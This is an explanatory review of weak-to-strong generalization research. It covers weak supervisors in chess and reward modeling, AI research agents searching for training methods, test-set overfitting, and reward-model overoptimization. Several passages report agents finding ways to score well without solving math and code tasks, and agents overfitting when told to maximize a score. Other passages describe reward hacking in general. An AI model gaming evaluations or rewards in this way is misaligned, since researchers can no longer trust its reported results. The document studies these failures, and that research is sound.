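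Single-move labels leave out how uncertain the supervisor was about each move, which probably hurts most when the supervisor is weak and many of its choices are close to guesses. But neither this nor the open-ended format can fully explain the weaker results, because the Qwen3 students also had single-move labels and open-ended answers and still recovered most of the gap.

Systematic blunders fit the 2023 results better. A person may play different moves in the same position on different days, and *Transcendence* drew on the games of many people. *Chessformer* (2026), which models human play at different levels, describes low-rated play as "stochastic and inconsistent", so many of the errors in such play should cancel out. The weak labels of 2023 came from one model that always gave its most likely move, which removed most of the random variation and left mistakes that the supervisor would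 make every time. A student can learn such mistakes if they follow a pattern. Human play also partly follows patterns. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), each Maia network was best at predicting players near the level it had trained on. None of these studies measured how regular the 2023 supervisors' blunders were, so this explanation remains an inference.

The training schedule may have led the chess students to copy more of their supervisors' errors. In the 2023 experiment, the chess students were trained on their weak labels for five passes, with no early stopping. The classification students were trained for two passes, and their training could be stopped early, but they still picked up some of their supervisors' errors. The Qwen3 and OLMo2 chess students were trained for one pass. Rerunning the 2023 chess experiment with shorter training would show how much of the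 weak result came from the schedule.

Finally, hard puzzles usually require a player to search, which means working through possible moves and replies. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes a 270-million-parameter network that, without searching, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people. But as *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) points out, networks of this kind learn by imitating a stronger, slower teacher. A weak supervisor cannot provide the labels such a teacher would, so its student has to find the answer using what it learned from ordinary games.

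The student models of 2023 had to answer at once, and writing out the calculation first may help. *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote about 12,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per puzzle and solved 77%, while a chat version that wrote about 900 tokens solved 38%. The two models may differ in other ways, and GPT-5 still solved only 31% of expert puzzles, compared with 95% of beginner ones.

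The need for search cannot explain everything either, since the strong ceiling in 2023 kept rising with model size even though those models also had to answer immediately. It is consistent with the failure on puzzles rated above 2000, where training on correct labels for easier puzzles brought no improvement. Larger models could learn more from correct answers to hard puzzles, but training on weak labels or easy examples did not produce the same skill.

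## Why do weak labels teach reward models so little?

When supervisor and student were close in size, students in the founding study could recover more than 40% of the performance gap in chess, but almost never more than 20% in reward modeling.

### Learning from pairs of responses

In the experiment by Burns and colleagues, the reward model reads the conversation once with each of the two replies and scores them separately. The function that converts the difference between the scores into a probability is called the sigmoid:

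P(second reply preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*₂ − *s*₁))

If the student scores the two replies 0.4 and 1.2, the difference is 0.8, which gives a probability of 0.69 that the second is better. When a human labeler chose the second reply, the target is 1, and training pushes the scores further apart. With a weak label, the target is the supervisor's own probability. If that is 0.55, training pulls the student's probability down toward 0.55 and shrinks the score difference toward 0.2, making the student less confident even if it was right to favor the second reply.

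A reward model's predicted probability that one reply is preferred depends only on the difference between the two replies' scores. Adding 10 to both scores leaves the probability unchanged, so a label carries no information about whether either reply is good. The label also doesn't show why one reply was preferred.

The supervisors trained on half of the ChatGPT comparisons and labeled the other half, and the students made one pass through the weak labels.

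### About a tenth of the gap

PGR was usually about 10%. For example, if a supervisor scored 65% and the strong ceiling was 75%, a typical student would score 66%. PGR was 30% to 40% in one experiment, but that experiment used the correct answers to decide when to stop training.

The students copied some of their supervisors' errors, as they did on the other tasks. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, the student's accuracy often rose at first, then began to fall well before the end of the single pass. Stopping each student at its best point, which requires knowing the correct answers, added only about 5 points to PGR, compared with 15 on the classification tasks. Most of the shortfall in reward modeling was therefore present even at the students' best point.

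### What raised the score

Burns and colleagues suspected that weak labels work better when the student already represents the task clearly. Earlier research had found that a language model trained further on unlabeled online reviews develops a clear internal representation of sentiment. They tried a similar method, which they call generative finetuning. Before training the student on weak labels, they trained it to predict the text of the responses in the comparison data. This training ignored the preferences and included the responses that labelers had ranked worst, so it should not have revealed which ones people liked.

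Generative finetuning raised PGR by about 10 to 20 points. It also improves models trained on correct labels, so the researchers gave the strong ceiling the same finetuning before measuring the gain. However, people or stronger models wrote some of the responses, so the student may have benefited from seeing better answers than it could have written itself. A superhuman student would not have that advantage.

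Combining generative finetuning with the best stopping point raised PGR to about 30–40%, in the range of the classification and chess results. The stopping rule can't be used in practice, but the result shows that the students could do considerably better with the same weak labels.

### Do noisy human labels explain the result?

The human choices that serve as ground truth in this task are inconsistent. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) analyzed MultiPref, a public dataset in which two crowd workers and two experts judged each pair of responses. The two experts disagreed 50.1% of the time. Some of these disagreements may be mild, since the scale has five points and allows ties. But even on pairs where the experts agreed with each other and the crowd workers did too, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

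People also contradict their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated some of their comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 cases. Experts often disagree with each other even when they take their time. In OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), professionals compared work from their own occupation, spent over an hour on each comparison on average, and agreed with each other 71% of the time.

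Published datasets can look much more consistent, partly because their makers clean the labels. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), kappa for helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after reviewers checked the annotations. Its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), reports 0.890.

Noise lowers the measured accuracy of every model, including the strong ceiling, and so narrows the gap. That does not by itself produce a low PGR. Suppose the recorded preference is wrong at random on 20% of the test pairs:

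| | Supervisor | Student | Strong ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 70% | 80% | 90% | 0.5 |
| Measured accuracy | 62% | 68% | 74% | 0.5 |

The gap shrinks from 20 points to 12, but the student's gain shrinks in the same proportion. This kind of noise makes PGR less precise but doesn't push it toward 10%. Random errors in the labels used to train the ceiling model would, if anything, raise PGR, because they lower the ceiling.

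An experiment on training chatbots directly from preferences fits this reasoning. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) trained small models on part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, and used them to label the rest. Larger models trained on these weak labels did better than models trained on the human labels for the same pairs, both on harmlessness and on the two subjects combined. On helpfulness, they did better only when trained on just the labels about which the small model was most confident. The results come from single runs judged by another reward model, but they suggest that human labels can be noisy enough for a student trained on weak labels to outperform one trained on the human labels, the opposite of the 2023 result.

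### Preferences that mix several qualities

Much of the disagreement between raters is not random. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that raters diverged on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. The researchers examined samples of these pairs by hand and attributed most disagreements to individual taste or vague requests. Answer length contributed to 38% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. In one case, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the raters had to choose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one.

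A preference label combines several judgments into one choice. On a science question, the one obvious rule for a pretrained model is to pick the true answer. In preference data, a student could learn to favor the more accurate reply, the longer one or the better organized one, and each of these rules fits some of the labels. A weak supervisor that cannot check accuracy may rely on length and layout. Its labels then favor a rule that the student also learns easily, so the student is unlikely to depart from it.

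Labels can also reflect the conventions of a particular group of labelers, such as how long an answer should be or when a chatbot should refuse. The strong ceiling learns these conventions from the labelers' own choices, while the student can learn them only as far as the supervisor did. Some of the ceiling's lead would then come from knowledge that the student never had, which elicitation could not recover. Both accounts are plausible, but the 2023 experiments did not test either.

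### Does the pretrained model represent the concept clearly?

Another possibility is that a pretrained model has a clear representation of truth or sentiment but only a vague one of which reply a ChatGPT labeler would prefer. The gain from generative finetuning supports this, although the finetuning may also have helped by making the student familiar with the style of the responses.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide more general evidence in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They tested hundreds of versions of two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo, saved at different points in pretraining. Only the later versions outperformed their supervisors. Success also correlated with how well a linear function of the model's activations could pick out the relevant concept. This correlation does not show what caused the success, because almost everything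 about a model improves during pretraining.

Burns and colleagues left the matter open. They listed the difference between the classification and reward modeling results among the questions for future work.

### Testing on a different set of preferences

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, May 2026) examined whether a weakly supervised reward model still works on preferences from another source. The study used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, with different kinds of labels. Anthropic's two contain human choices between two replies, HelpSteer3 uses graded human preferences, and UltraFeedback uses ratings by GPT-4. PKU-SafeRLHF compares safer replies with less safe ones, and RAIL applies several criteria for responsible AI.

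Llama 3.2 1B supervised Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen3 1.7B supervised Qwen3 8B. Unlike the supervisors in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, these two labeled data from the same dataset they had trained on, and only the test data differed.

The table shows accuracy in percent when training and test data came from the same dataset, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | Student | Supervisor | Naive finetuning | Strong ceiling | PGR |
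|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | Llama | 74.0 | 75.7 | 79.3 | 32% |
| Anthropic Helpful | Llama | 69.5 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 99% |
| UltraFeedback | Llama | 74.9 | 76.7 | 77.3 | 73% |
| Anthropic Harmless | Llama | 70.0 | 73.1 | 72.5 | 123% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama | 85.9 | 90.8 | 89.3 | 146% |
| RAIL | Llama | 89.2 | 90.2 | 91.1 | 56% |
| HelpSteer3 | Qwen | 75.7 | 72.7 | 79.2 | −88% |
| Anthropic Helpful | Qwen | 71.1 | 71.5 | 71.3 | 173% |
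| UltraFeedback | Qwen | 77.0 | 76.6 | 77.4 | −89% |
| Anthropic Harmless | Qwen | 71.8 | 73.3 | 72.7 | 161% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Qwen | 88.0 | 88.8 | 88.1 | about 1,000% |
| RAIL | Qwen | 89.3 | 88.8 | 92.0 | −19% |

The PGRs vary widely because the gaps between supervisor and ceiling are so small. Four of the six Qwen gaps are under one point, about the size of the variation between runs. The averages over all twelve rows are more informative. The supervisors scored 78.0%, the students 79.2% and the ceilings 80.2%, which implies a PGR of about 54%. Nearly all of the gain came from Llama, and the Qwen students did slightly worse than their supervisors on average.

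So reward models do not always recover as little as they did in 2023. One likely reason the Llama models did better is that they had already been tuned as chat assistants, which usually involves training on human preferences, whereas the 2023 models had only been pretrained. If so, this supports the view that the 2023 students lacked a clear representation of what labelers prefer.

HelpSteer3 provides a rough check on rater noise. Its reported rater agreement is very high, and it has the widest gap for both students, as expected if noise narrows gaps. But its clean labels did not produce a high PGR. The Llama student recovered a smaller share of the gap there than on any other dataset, and the Qwen student lost three points. This comparison is only suggestive, because HelpSteer3 also has much longer conversations than the other datasets and fewer training examples than the other two helpfulness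 datasets.

### What is lost between datasets

Accuracy could drop sharply on another dataset. The Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 75.7% there but only 54.4% on Anthropic Helpful, not far above guessing. A Llama model trained on correct labels from Anthropic Helpful itself scored 72.6%.

As Le and colleagues conclude, good results within a dataset can make a reward model look more reliable than it is, but weak labels cause only a small part of the shortfall when it is tested on a different dataset. On average, naive students in such tests scored 6.37 points below a strong model trained on correct labels from the test dataset. Strong models trained on correct labels from the original dataset scored 5.22 points below it. Using weak labels instead of correct ones lowered scores by the other 1.15 points, about the same as the 1.01-point drop within a dataset.

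The students also kept their lead over their supervisors on datasets they weren't trained on. Naive students beat their supervisors in 22 of the 24 combinations of student, training dataset and test dataset, tied in one and fell 0.04 points short in the other. They led by 2.4 points on average, twice their lead within a single dataset, because the supervisors transferred poorly too.

The 5.22 points show that strong models learn a good deal from preference data that applies only to that data, even when every label is correct. This makes it more plausible that part of the ChatGPT ceiling's lead in the 2023 result came from the conventions of particular labelers.

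### Representation drift and anchoring

Le and colleagues propose that training on weak labels moves the student's representations away from the general ones it learned in pretraining and toward features of a single dataset. They compared the activations of trained Llama students with those of the original model and found most of the change in the middle and final layers.

Their remedy, called Representation Anchoring, keeps a frozen copy of the original model during training and adds a penalty to the loss:

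Loss = weak-label loss + λ · *D*

*D* is the average squared difference between the student's final-layer activations and the frozen copy's, measured over the text of both responses. The weight λ was 0.0001. Larger values kept the student closer to the original model but made it less accurate, so some drift is useful.

The next table compares anchoring to naive finetuning, the confidence loss, and SEAM, in which the strong model writes reasons that the weak model uses to choose a label. It shows how many points the students scored below a strong model trained on correct labels from the test dataset.

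| Method | Same dataset | Different dataset | Share of the latter due to weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive finetuning | 1.01 | 6.37 | 1.15 |
| Confidence loss | 1.56 | 6.27 | 1.05 |
| SEAM | 8.73 | 8.05 | 2.83 |
| Anchoring | −0.11 | 5.45 | 0.23 |

Anchoring removed most of the cost of weak labels and left the difference between datasets almost untouched. The confidence loss, which had helped so much on classification at very wide gaps, made little difference here. (Anthropic's later experiments on chat preferences tried other methods.)

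The effect of anchoring varied. In the transfer from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful, it raised the Llama student's score from 54.4% to 61.2% but lowered Qwen's from 59.4% to 56.8%, below the supervisor's score. Neither stronger anchoring nor anchoring a different layer fixed the drop.

The evidence that drift is the cause is indirect. The researchers froze the activations of Llama students trained on HelpSteer3 and trained a simple classifier on them with correct labels. On Anthropic Helpful, the classifier reached 60.0% with the anchored student's activations and 55.1% with the naive student's, so anchoring preserved useful information. But other ways of restraining training also helped the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3. The table shows the student's lead, in points, over its supervisor on the two other helpfulness datasets.

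| Method | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Naive finetuning | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Early stopping | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| Penalty on changes to the weights | 4.2 | 9.0 |
| Anchoring | 8.2 | 7.9 |

Burns and colleagues tried several ways of restraining the student's weights in preliminary experiments and found no significant improvement. The datasets also differ in prompts, style and labeling rules, and Le and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these factors or show that drift is the only cause.

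They also checked, without training a policy, whether better accuracy on pairs carries over to choosing the best of four responses. On UltraFeedback, the anchored Llama models picked the top response 2.2 percentage points more often than the naive ones, averaged over three training datasets.

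## Do better methods remove the differences between tasks?

Each method that Burns and colleagues added to naive finetuning helped mainly on one kind of task: the confidence loss on classification, bootstrapping on chess, and generative finetuning on reward modeling. A low PGR can therefore mean that a task is hard to supervise weakly, or only that nobody has found a suitable method yet. The best evidence on this comes from Wen and colleagues' April 2026 study, in which AI agents searched for training methods using the same two models on three tasks with the same answer format.

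### Three tasks, one pair of models

The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters. The student was Qwen3-4B-Base, a newer model with four billion parameters that had only been pretrained. The researchers wanted a wide gap between the two models, a supervisor that did better than guessing on every task, and models small enough to finetune in under two hours.

In each task, the model makes a judgment with two possible answers. For chat preference, it decides which of two replies is better. For mathematics and code, it decides whether a proposed solution is correct, which is a different skill from writing one. The researchers tested the students on data like the training data and on shifted data, which was harder or came from other sources.

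| Task | Training and similar test data | Shifted test data |
|---|---|---|
| Chat preference | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, two benchmarks for reward models |
| Mathematics | Problems from DAPO-Math-17K | Problems from AIME, a US school competition, 2024 and 2025 |
| Code | Easy to medium problems from TACO, a set of programming problems | Medium-hard to very hard problems from TACO |

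The researchers first tuned four earlier methods by hand: naive finetuning, training only on the labels the supervisor was confident about, a method that relied on the strong model's own zero-shot answers, and reinforcement learning that trained the strong model to write critiques to help the supervisor judge. They also tried a carefully written prompt with no training. Most of these baselines had a PGR of around 0.2, so they left most of the gap open on all three tasks. Chat preference did not stand out the way reward modeling had in 2023, when students usually recovered about a tenth of the gap.

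### The search for better methods

On chat preference, two of the researchers spent seven days on the four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same task for five days. Each agent had its own workspace and shared findings and code with the others. The agents had no access to the correct labels, but they could send predictions to a server that returned a PGR. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data or using tools that examine a model's internal activations. The agents chose and ran the experiments themselves. After 800 combined hours and about $18,000, their best method had a PGR of 0.97.

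The starting directions made a large difference. A second team of nine agents that didn't get them soon settled on a few similar ideas, mostly self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. According to Anthropic, that team still reached almost three times the human score. A fixed workflow also made the agents less effective.

The comparison with people favors the agents. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The people were also tuning existing methods, while the agents started from the researchers' code and were free to invent new methods. The result is better evidence that the older methods left a lot of room for improvement than that agents are better researchers than people. This room for improvement was not obvious beforehand, since none of the additions EleutherAI tried had convincingly helped.

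### Estimating when the weak label is wrong

One of the discovered methods, EM Posterior, reached a PGR of 0.78. It treats each weak label as unreliable evidence and combines it with the strong model's existing prediction.

1. Before any training, the strong model compares each pair of replies several times, with different prompts and with the replies in both orders. Each time, the method records how much more probable the model finds one answer than the other. Together these margins give the strong model's initial probability that reply A is better. Using both orders helps cancel any habit of favoring the reply that comes first.
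2. The method estimates how often the supervisor errs on different kinds of comparison. It looks at the supervisor's confidence, the size of the strong model's margins, how much they vary between prompts, and whether the two models agree.
3. It combines the weak label and the strong model's initial probability into a corrected label.
4. The student trains on the corrected labels. Its predictions then take the place of the untrained model's, and the method estimates the supervisor's errors and corrects the labels again. It does this twice.

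The third step is Bayes' rule. Let π be the strong model's initial probability that A is better, *t* the chance that the supervisor picks A when A really is better, and *f* the chance that it picks A when B is better. If the supervisor has picked A, the corrected probability is

P(A is better) = *t*π / (*t*π + *f*(1 − π))

In an invented example, the strong model leans toward B and gives A a probability of only 0.3, but the supervisor picks A.

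| Kind of comparison | *t* | *f* | Corrected probability that A is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor usually reliable | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.66 |
| Supervisor close to guessing | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.34 |

In the first row, the weak label outweighs the strong model's prediction, while in the second it has almost no effect. The 2023 confidence loss also combines the two models' predictions, but at any point in training it gives the strong model's prediction the same weight on every item.

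The method has no correct labels, so it infers *t* and *f* by choosing the values that make the supervisor's labels most probable, given the strong model's initial predictions. If the supervisor picks A much more often when the strong model gives A the higher probability, *t* is probably well above *f*. This fails if the strong model initially gives A and B equal probability in every pair (π = 0.5). The supervisor's chance of picking A is then (*t* + *f*)/2, so a supervisor that is usually right fits the labels as well as one that is usually wrong.

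### Rewarding consistent answers

Wen and colleagues describe five of the discovered methods in detail, but not the one that scored 0.97. The best of the five scored 0.93 and relies on the supervisor even less than EM Posterior does.

The method begins with a probe, a simple function that reads the strong model's activations. It trains the probe without labels to find a direction in the activations that consistently separates the better reply from the worse one, whichever comes first. The probe divides the pairs into two groups but does not show which group has the better reply first, so the method chooses the assignment that agrees with most of the weak labels. It then sharply reduces the weight of training examples on which the probe and the supervisor disagree, and trains the student for one pass.

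After that, the method stops using labels. It makes small random changes to the student's weights and moves toward the changes that raise this score, averaged over 200 unlabeled training examples:

(1 − |*p* − (1 − *p*′)|) · |2*p* − 1|

Here *p* is the student's probability that the first reply is better, and *p*′ is its answer to the same question after the replies swap places. A student that answers 0.9 and then 0.15 is confident and nearly consistent, and scores 0.76. One that answers 0.9 both times prefers whichever reply comes first, and scores 0.16. The final step takes the answers of 16 students trained this way, drops the most extreme ones, and combines the rest into one prediction.

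A student that always preferred the longer reply would be perfectly consistent and could get a high score while ignoring quality, so the method depends on the earlier steps having already pointed the student toward the right concept. On this dataset they apparently did, which suggests that Qwen3-4B-Base already represented much of what the labelers preferred and that the older methods had failed to elicit it.

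Some of the other methods are much simpler. One trains the student for two passes on the half of the data the supervisor is most confident about, then for three passes on all the data at half the learning rate. This method scored 0.68, while the hand-tuned baselines, which included training on confident labels alone, scored at most 0.23 on this task. The second training phase probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Part of it may come from how the agents chose their winners.

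### From chat to mathematics and code

The researchers applied the two methods that worked best on chat preference to mathematics and code. They could adjust settings such as the learning rate, but not add or remove components. Anthropic reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code.

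The second method failed on code because it depends heavily on the strong model's zero-shot answers, which are much worse for code than for mathematics. Like the confidence loss, it favors the strong model's answers over the supervisor's, which hurts results when the strong model is wrong.

Better methods raised PGR on all three tasks but also widened the differences between them. The hand-tuned baselines had mostly been near 0.2 on every task. With the best new method, chat and mathematics had nearly the same PGR, while code was far behind at 0.47, about twice the best human result. The shift to harder test problems may not explain this gap, because the mathematics test also included competition problems and the method did well there. In chess, though, models trained on easy puzzles had gained nothing on hard ones.

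It is less clear that code is inherently harder to supervise. The agents designed these methods for chat preference, and a search on code might have found one that suited it better. The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem, particularly on mathematics and code, so the researchers ran the main search on chat preference alone. A fair comparison would use the best legitimate method for each task, which nobody has for code.

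### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

The researchers also tried one method, EM Posterior, at commercial scale. They applied it to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems and a dataset of preferences about how helpful chat replies are. The best configuration improved the score on held-out data by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

Wen and colleagues trace this to the first step of the method, where the strong model's margins between the two replies were too small to correct many labels. In the formula, when π is close to 0.5, the corrected label depends almost entirely on the supervisor's estimated reliability, and estimating that reliability also requires confident predictions from the strong model. They suspect that their prompt failed to elicit the model's knowledge. It asked only for a single-token answer, "A" or "B", and they had not tried letting the model reason first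 or measuring the probability it assigned to each reply as a whole.

This explanation is plausible but untested. If it is right, the trial failed because the strong model's untrained judgment was too poor to build on, which is nearly the same reason the second method failed on code. Better prompting might fix the problem for chat preferences, but a model that cannot tell whether a program works has less knowledge for prompting to elicit.

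Accounts of the trial differ on which method the researchers tested. Anthropic's announcement says it was the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* likewise reports that the best method showed no significant effect. The technical account says it was EM Posterior, which had scored 0.78. The trial is therefore weak evidence about the method that scored 0.97. It does show that a large gain on a four-billion-parameter model can disappear on a production model, and Wen and colleagues conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data.

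### What unlimited scoring does to the 0.97

Methods could be scored on the test set an unlimited number of times, so the test set was also used to choose them. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made it in effect a validation set.

The mildest consequence is that the winning score is partly luck. If the agents submit 100 equally good methods and chance typically moves each measured PGR by 0.03, the highest score will be about 0.075 too high on average. An error of that size could make a true PGR of 0.9 look like 0.97, but it cannot explain a rise from 0.23.

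The distortion could be larger if the agents use the scores to fit their methods to the particular test examples. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) tested for this with Claude agents on eight datasets, including reward modeling on HH-RLHF. The agents trained models and received scores on a validation set whose examples they could not see, for several hundred rounds on some datasets. They never received their scores on a separate holdout set, but these stayed close to the validation scores on all eight datasets.

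The agents did just as well when the only feedback was whether a new model beat the previous best. Unlike unlimited numerical scores, such limited feedback also allows a mathematical bound on the error in measured accuracy, because an agent can fit its choices to only a limited number of sequences of "better" and "not better". With 5,000 test examples, 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, the last winner's measured accuracy is within 4.7 percentage points of its true accuracy, at 95% confidence. If the gap between supervisor and ceiling were 20 points, that would still leave the PGR uncertain by 0.24. In practice, validation and holdout accuracy differed by at most 1.9 points.

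The same agents overfitted badly when the researchers gave them the validation examples with their labels and told them to maximize the score no matter what. At 38 of 102 recorded improvements, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. The agents in the April study were between these two conditions, because they had no labels but did have the test questions and could learn about the answers from repeated scoring.

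Bertran and colleagues also propose a check that would suit the 0.97 method. They give a fresh agent the training data and a description of the winning strategy, at most 128 tokens long, but no access to validation scores. If the strategy is sound, the fresh agent should get a similar result. The check caught all 38 overfitted models and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64.

For now, the transfer to mathematics is better evidence for the method than the 0.97, because the agents did not develop the method on that task. Its score of 0.94 there is hard to explain by luck or by fitting to the chat test set. The shifted test data are less reassuring than they seem, because some methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and code datasets also did well on the shifted problems. Limiting submissions would not have helped much either, since Wen and colleagues found that only a limit as strict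 as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours suppressed the gaming.

### Follow-up work and criticism

The code and data are public, but no independent group appears to have rerun the study. The closest follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), comes from an overlapping team. In it, agents looked for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in language models, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. The follow-up had no weak supervisor, so its results are not direct evidence about PGR.

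Its design addresses several weaknesses of the April study. The agents had to improve on three to five benchmarks at once, never saw the test examples, and did not know about a further hidden benchmark. The top method for each of the ten behaviors beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. When the agents optimized for only one benchmark, the result did not generalize, which is a reason for caution about the April methods because they came from a search on a single task. Chen and colleagues also warn that their top score is too high because it is the best of about 150. The paper version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), adds that they did not test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

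Others have made the case for hidden test data more generally. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) gave two kinds of agent the same task, finding and dividing up passages in recordings of Quran recitation. One kind memorized the scored examples and got much higher raw scores than the other, which avoided fitting its program to them. This difference disappeared once the researchers told the agents that the evaluation would also use held-out data. The forum post *takes on automating alignment*, a response to the April study, also recommends keeping validation data where the agents cannot reach it.

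Another criticism is that the April result may not extend to research without a score to optimize. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, class the study among narrow tasks that a program can grade, with a "bounded human comparison". They gave newer agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents handled the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the papers firmly rejected both results. Anthropic likewise acknowledges that the problem it chose is unusually well suited to automation because it has a single objective measure of success. That measure, PGR, requires the correct answers that supervisors of a superhuman model would lack.

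## What happens when a strong model is optimized against a weak reward model?

In the classification, chess and reward modeling experiments, the supervisor judged a fixed set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes its own responses, so training can steer it toward responses that the reward model misjudges. Suppose a reward model badly overrates one response in 1,000. This flaw would barely lower its accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons, but a policy that happens to write such a response during training can learn to write it every time.

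If training continues long enough, the reward may keep rising while true quality falls. Researchers call this overoptimization, and they use the broader term reward hacking for earning reward without doing the intended task.

### Choosing the best of 16 responses

The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which involves no training. The policy writes *n* responses, and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Suppose each response's score is its true quality plus an error, and that quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This reward model would rank 75% of random pairs correctly, close to the accuracy of many of the reward models discussed above.

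The highest of 16 scores averages about 2.5, but the true quality of that response averages only about 1.25, because quality and error vary equally and so contribute equally to a high score. Picking by true quality would give an average of 1.77. Picking by score therefore achieves about 70% of the possible gain, but the score makes that gain look twice as large as it is.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the general rule for independent normal errors. When quality and error both average 0, it is

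expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If the error had a standard deviation of 2, the best of 16 responses would score almost 4 but have a true quality of only 0.79. A larger search would still improve true quality, because with errors like these, a worse reward model reduces the gain from searching but never makes it negative.

Heavy-tailed errors, in which extreme values are far more common than in a normal distribution, can make true quality fall. Suppose another reward model scores 99% of responses perfectly but overrates the other 1%, whatever their quality, by anywhere from tens to many thousands of points. It would rank about 99% of random pairs correctly. The table shows the average true quality of the response each reward model picks.

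| Responses to choose from | Normal errors, 75% of pairs correct | Heavy-tailed errors, 99% of pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | about 0 |

The more accurate reward model picks the best of 16 responses, because a set that small usually contains no overrated ones. A set of 1,000 contains about ten overrated responses, and the model picks the one it overrates most regardless of its quality, so the result is no better than a random response.

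Developers often try to prevent this with a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the trained policy's probabilities for different responses have moved from the original policy's. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this is not enough when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. A policy can earn an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence and no gain in true quality, because it only has to write an enormously overrated response once in a while. But if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, loosening the penalty keeps raising true quality.

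Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed, meaning that extreme scores were rare. This makes enormous errors less of a concern, but the researchers doubt that real errors are independent of quality. Capping the reward would rule out the extreme case, though not milder overoptimization.

### How true quality rises and then falls

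To avoid paying for huge numbers of human judgments, Gao and colleagues measured overoptimization using a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They treated its scores, which they call the gold reward, as the true quality of a response. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses and used 90,000 of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning.

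Gao and colleagues' setup resembles the original weak-to-strong study. In both, a small model learns from correct labels and then supervises a larger one. But Gao and colleagues do not report a policy trained directly on the gold reward, so there is no strong ceiling for calculating PGR.

The gold reward rose at first and later fell. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, these formulas fit the gain *R* in gold reward:

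Best-of-n: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

Reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

In the best-of-n formula, α is the initial rate of improvement and β controls how quickly further optimization undoes that improvement. The gain peaks at *d* = α/2β, where it equals α²/4β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when *d* is 2.5 and falls to zero when *d* is 5. Halving β would double both the peak gain and the distance at which it occurs. The researchers chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

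Larger proxies had a smaller β. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every proxy size, so a larger proxy mainly slowed the decline. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing.

The best-of-16 example shows that independent normal errors cannot explain the decline. Gao and colleagues think this happens mostly because the policy moves away from the kinds of responses the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores even when the extra length no longer helps.

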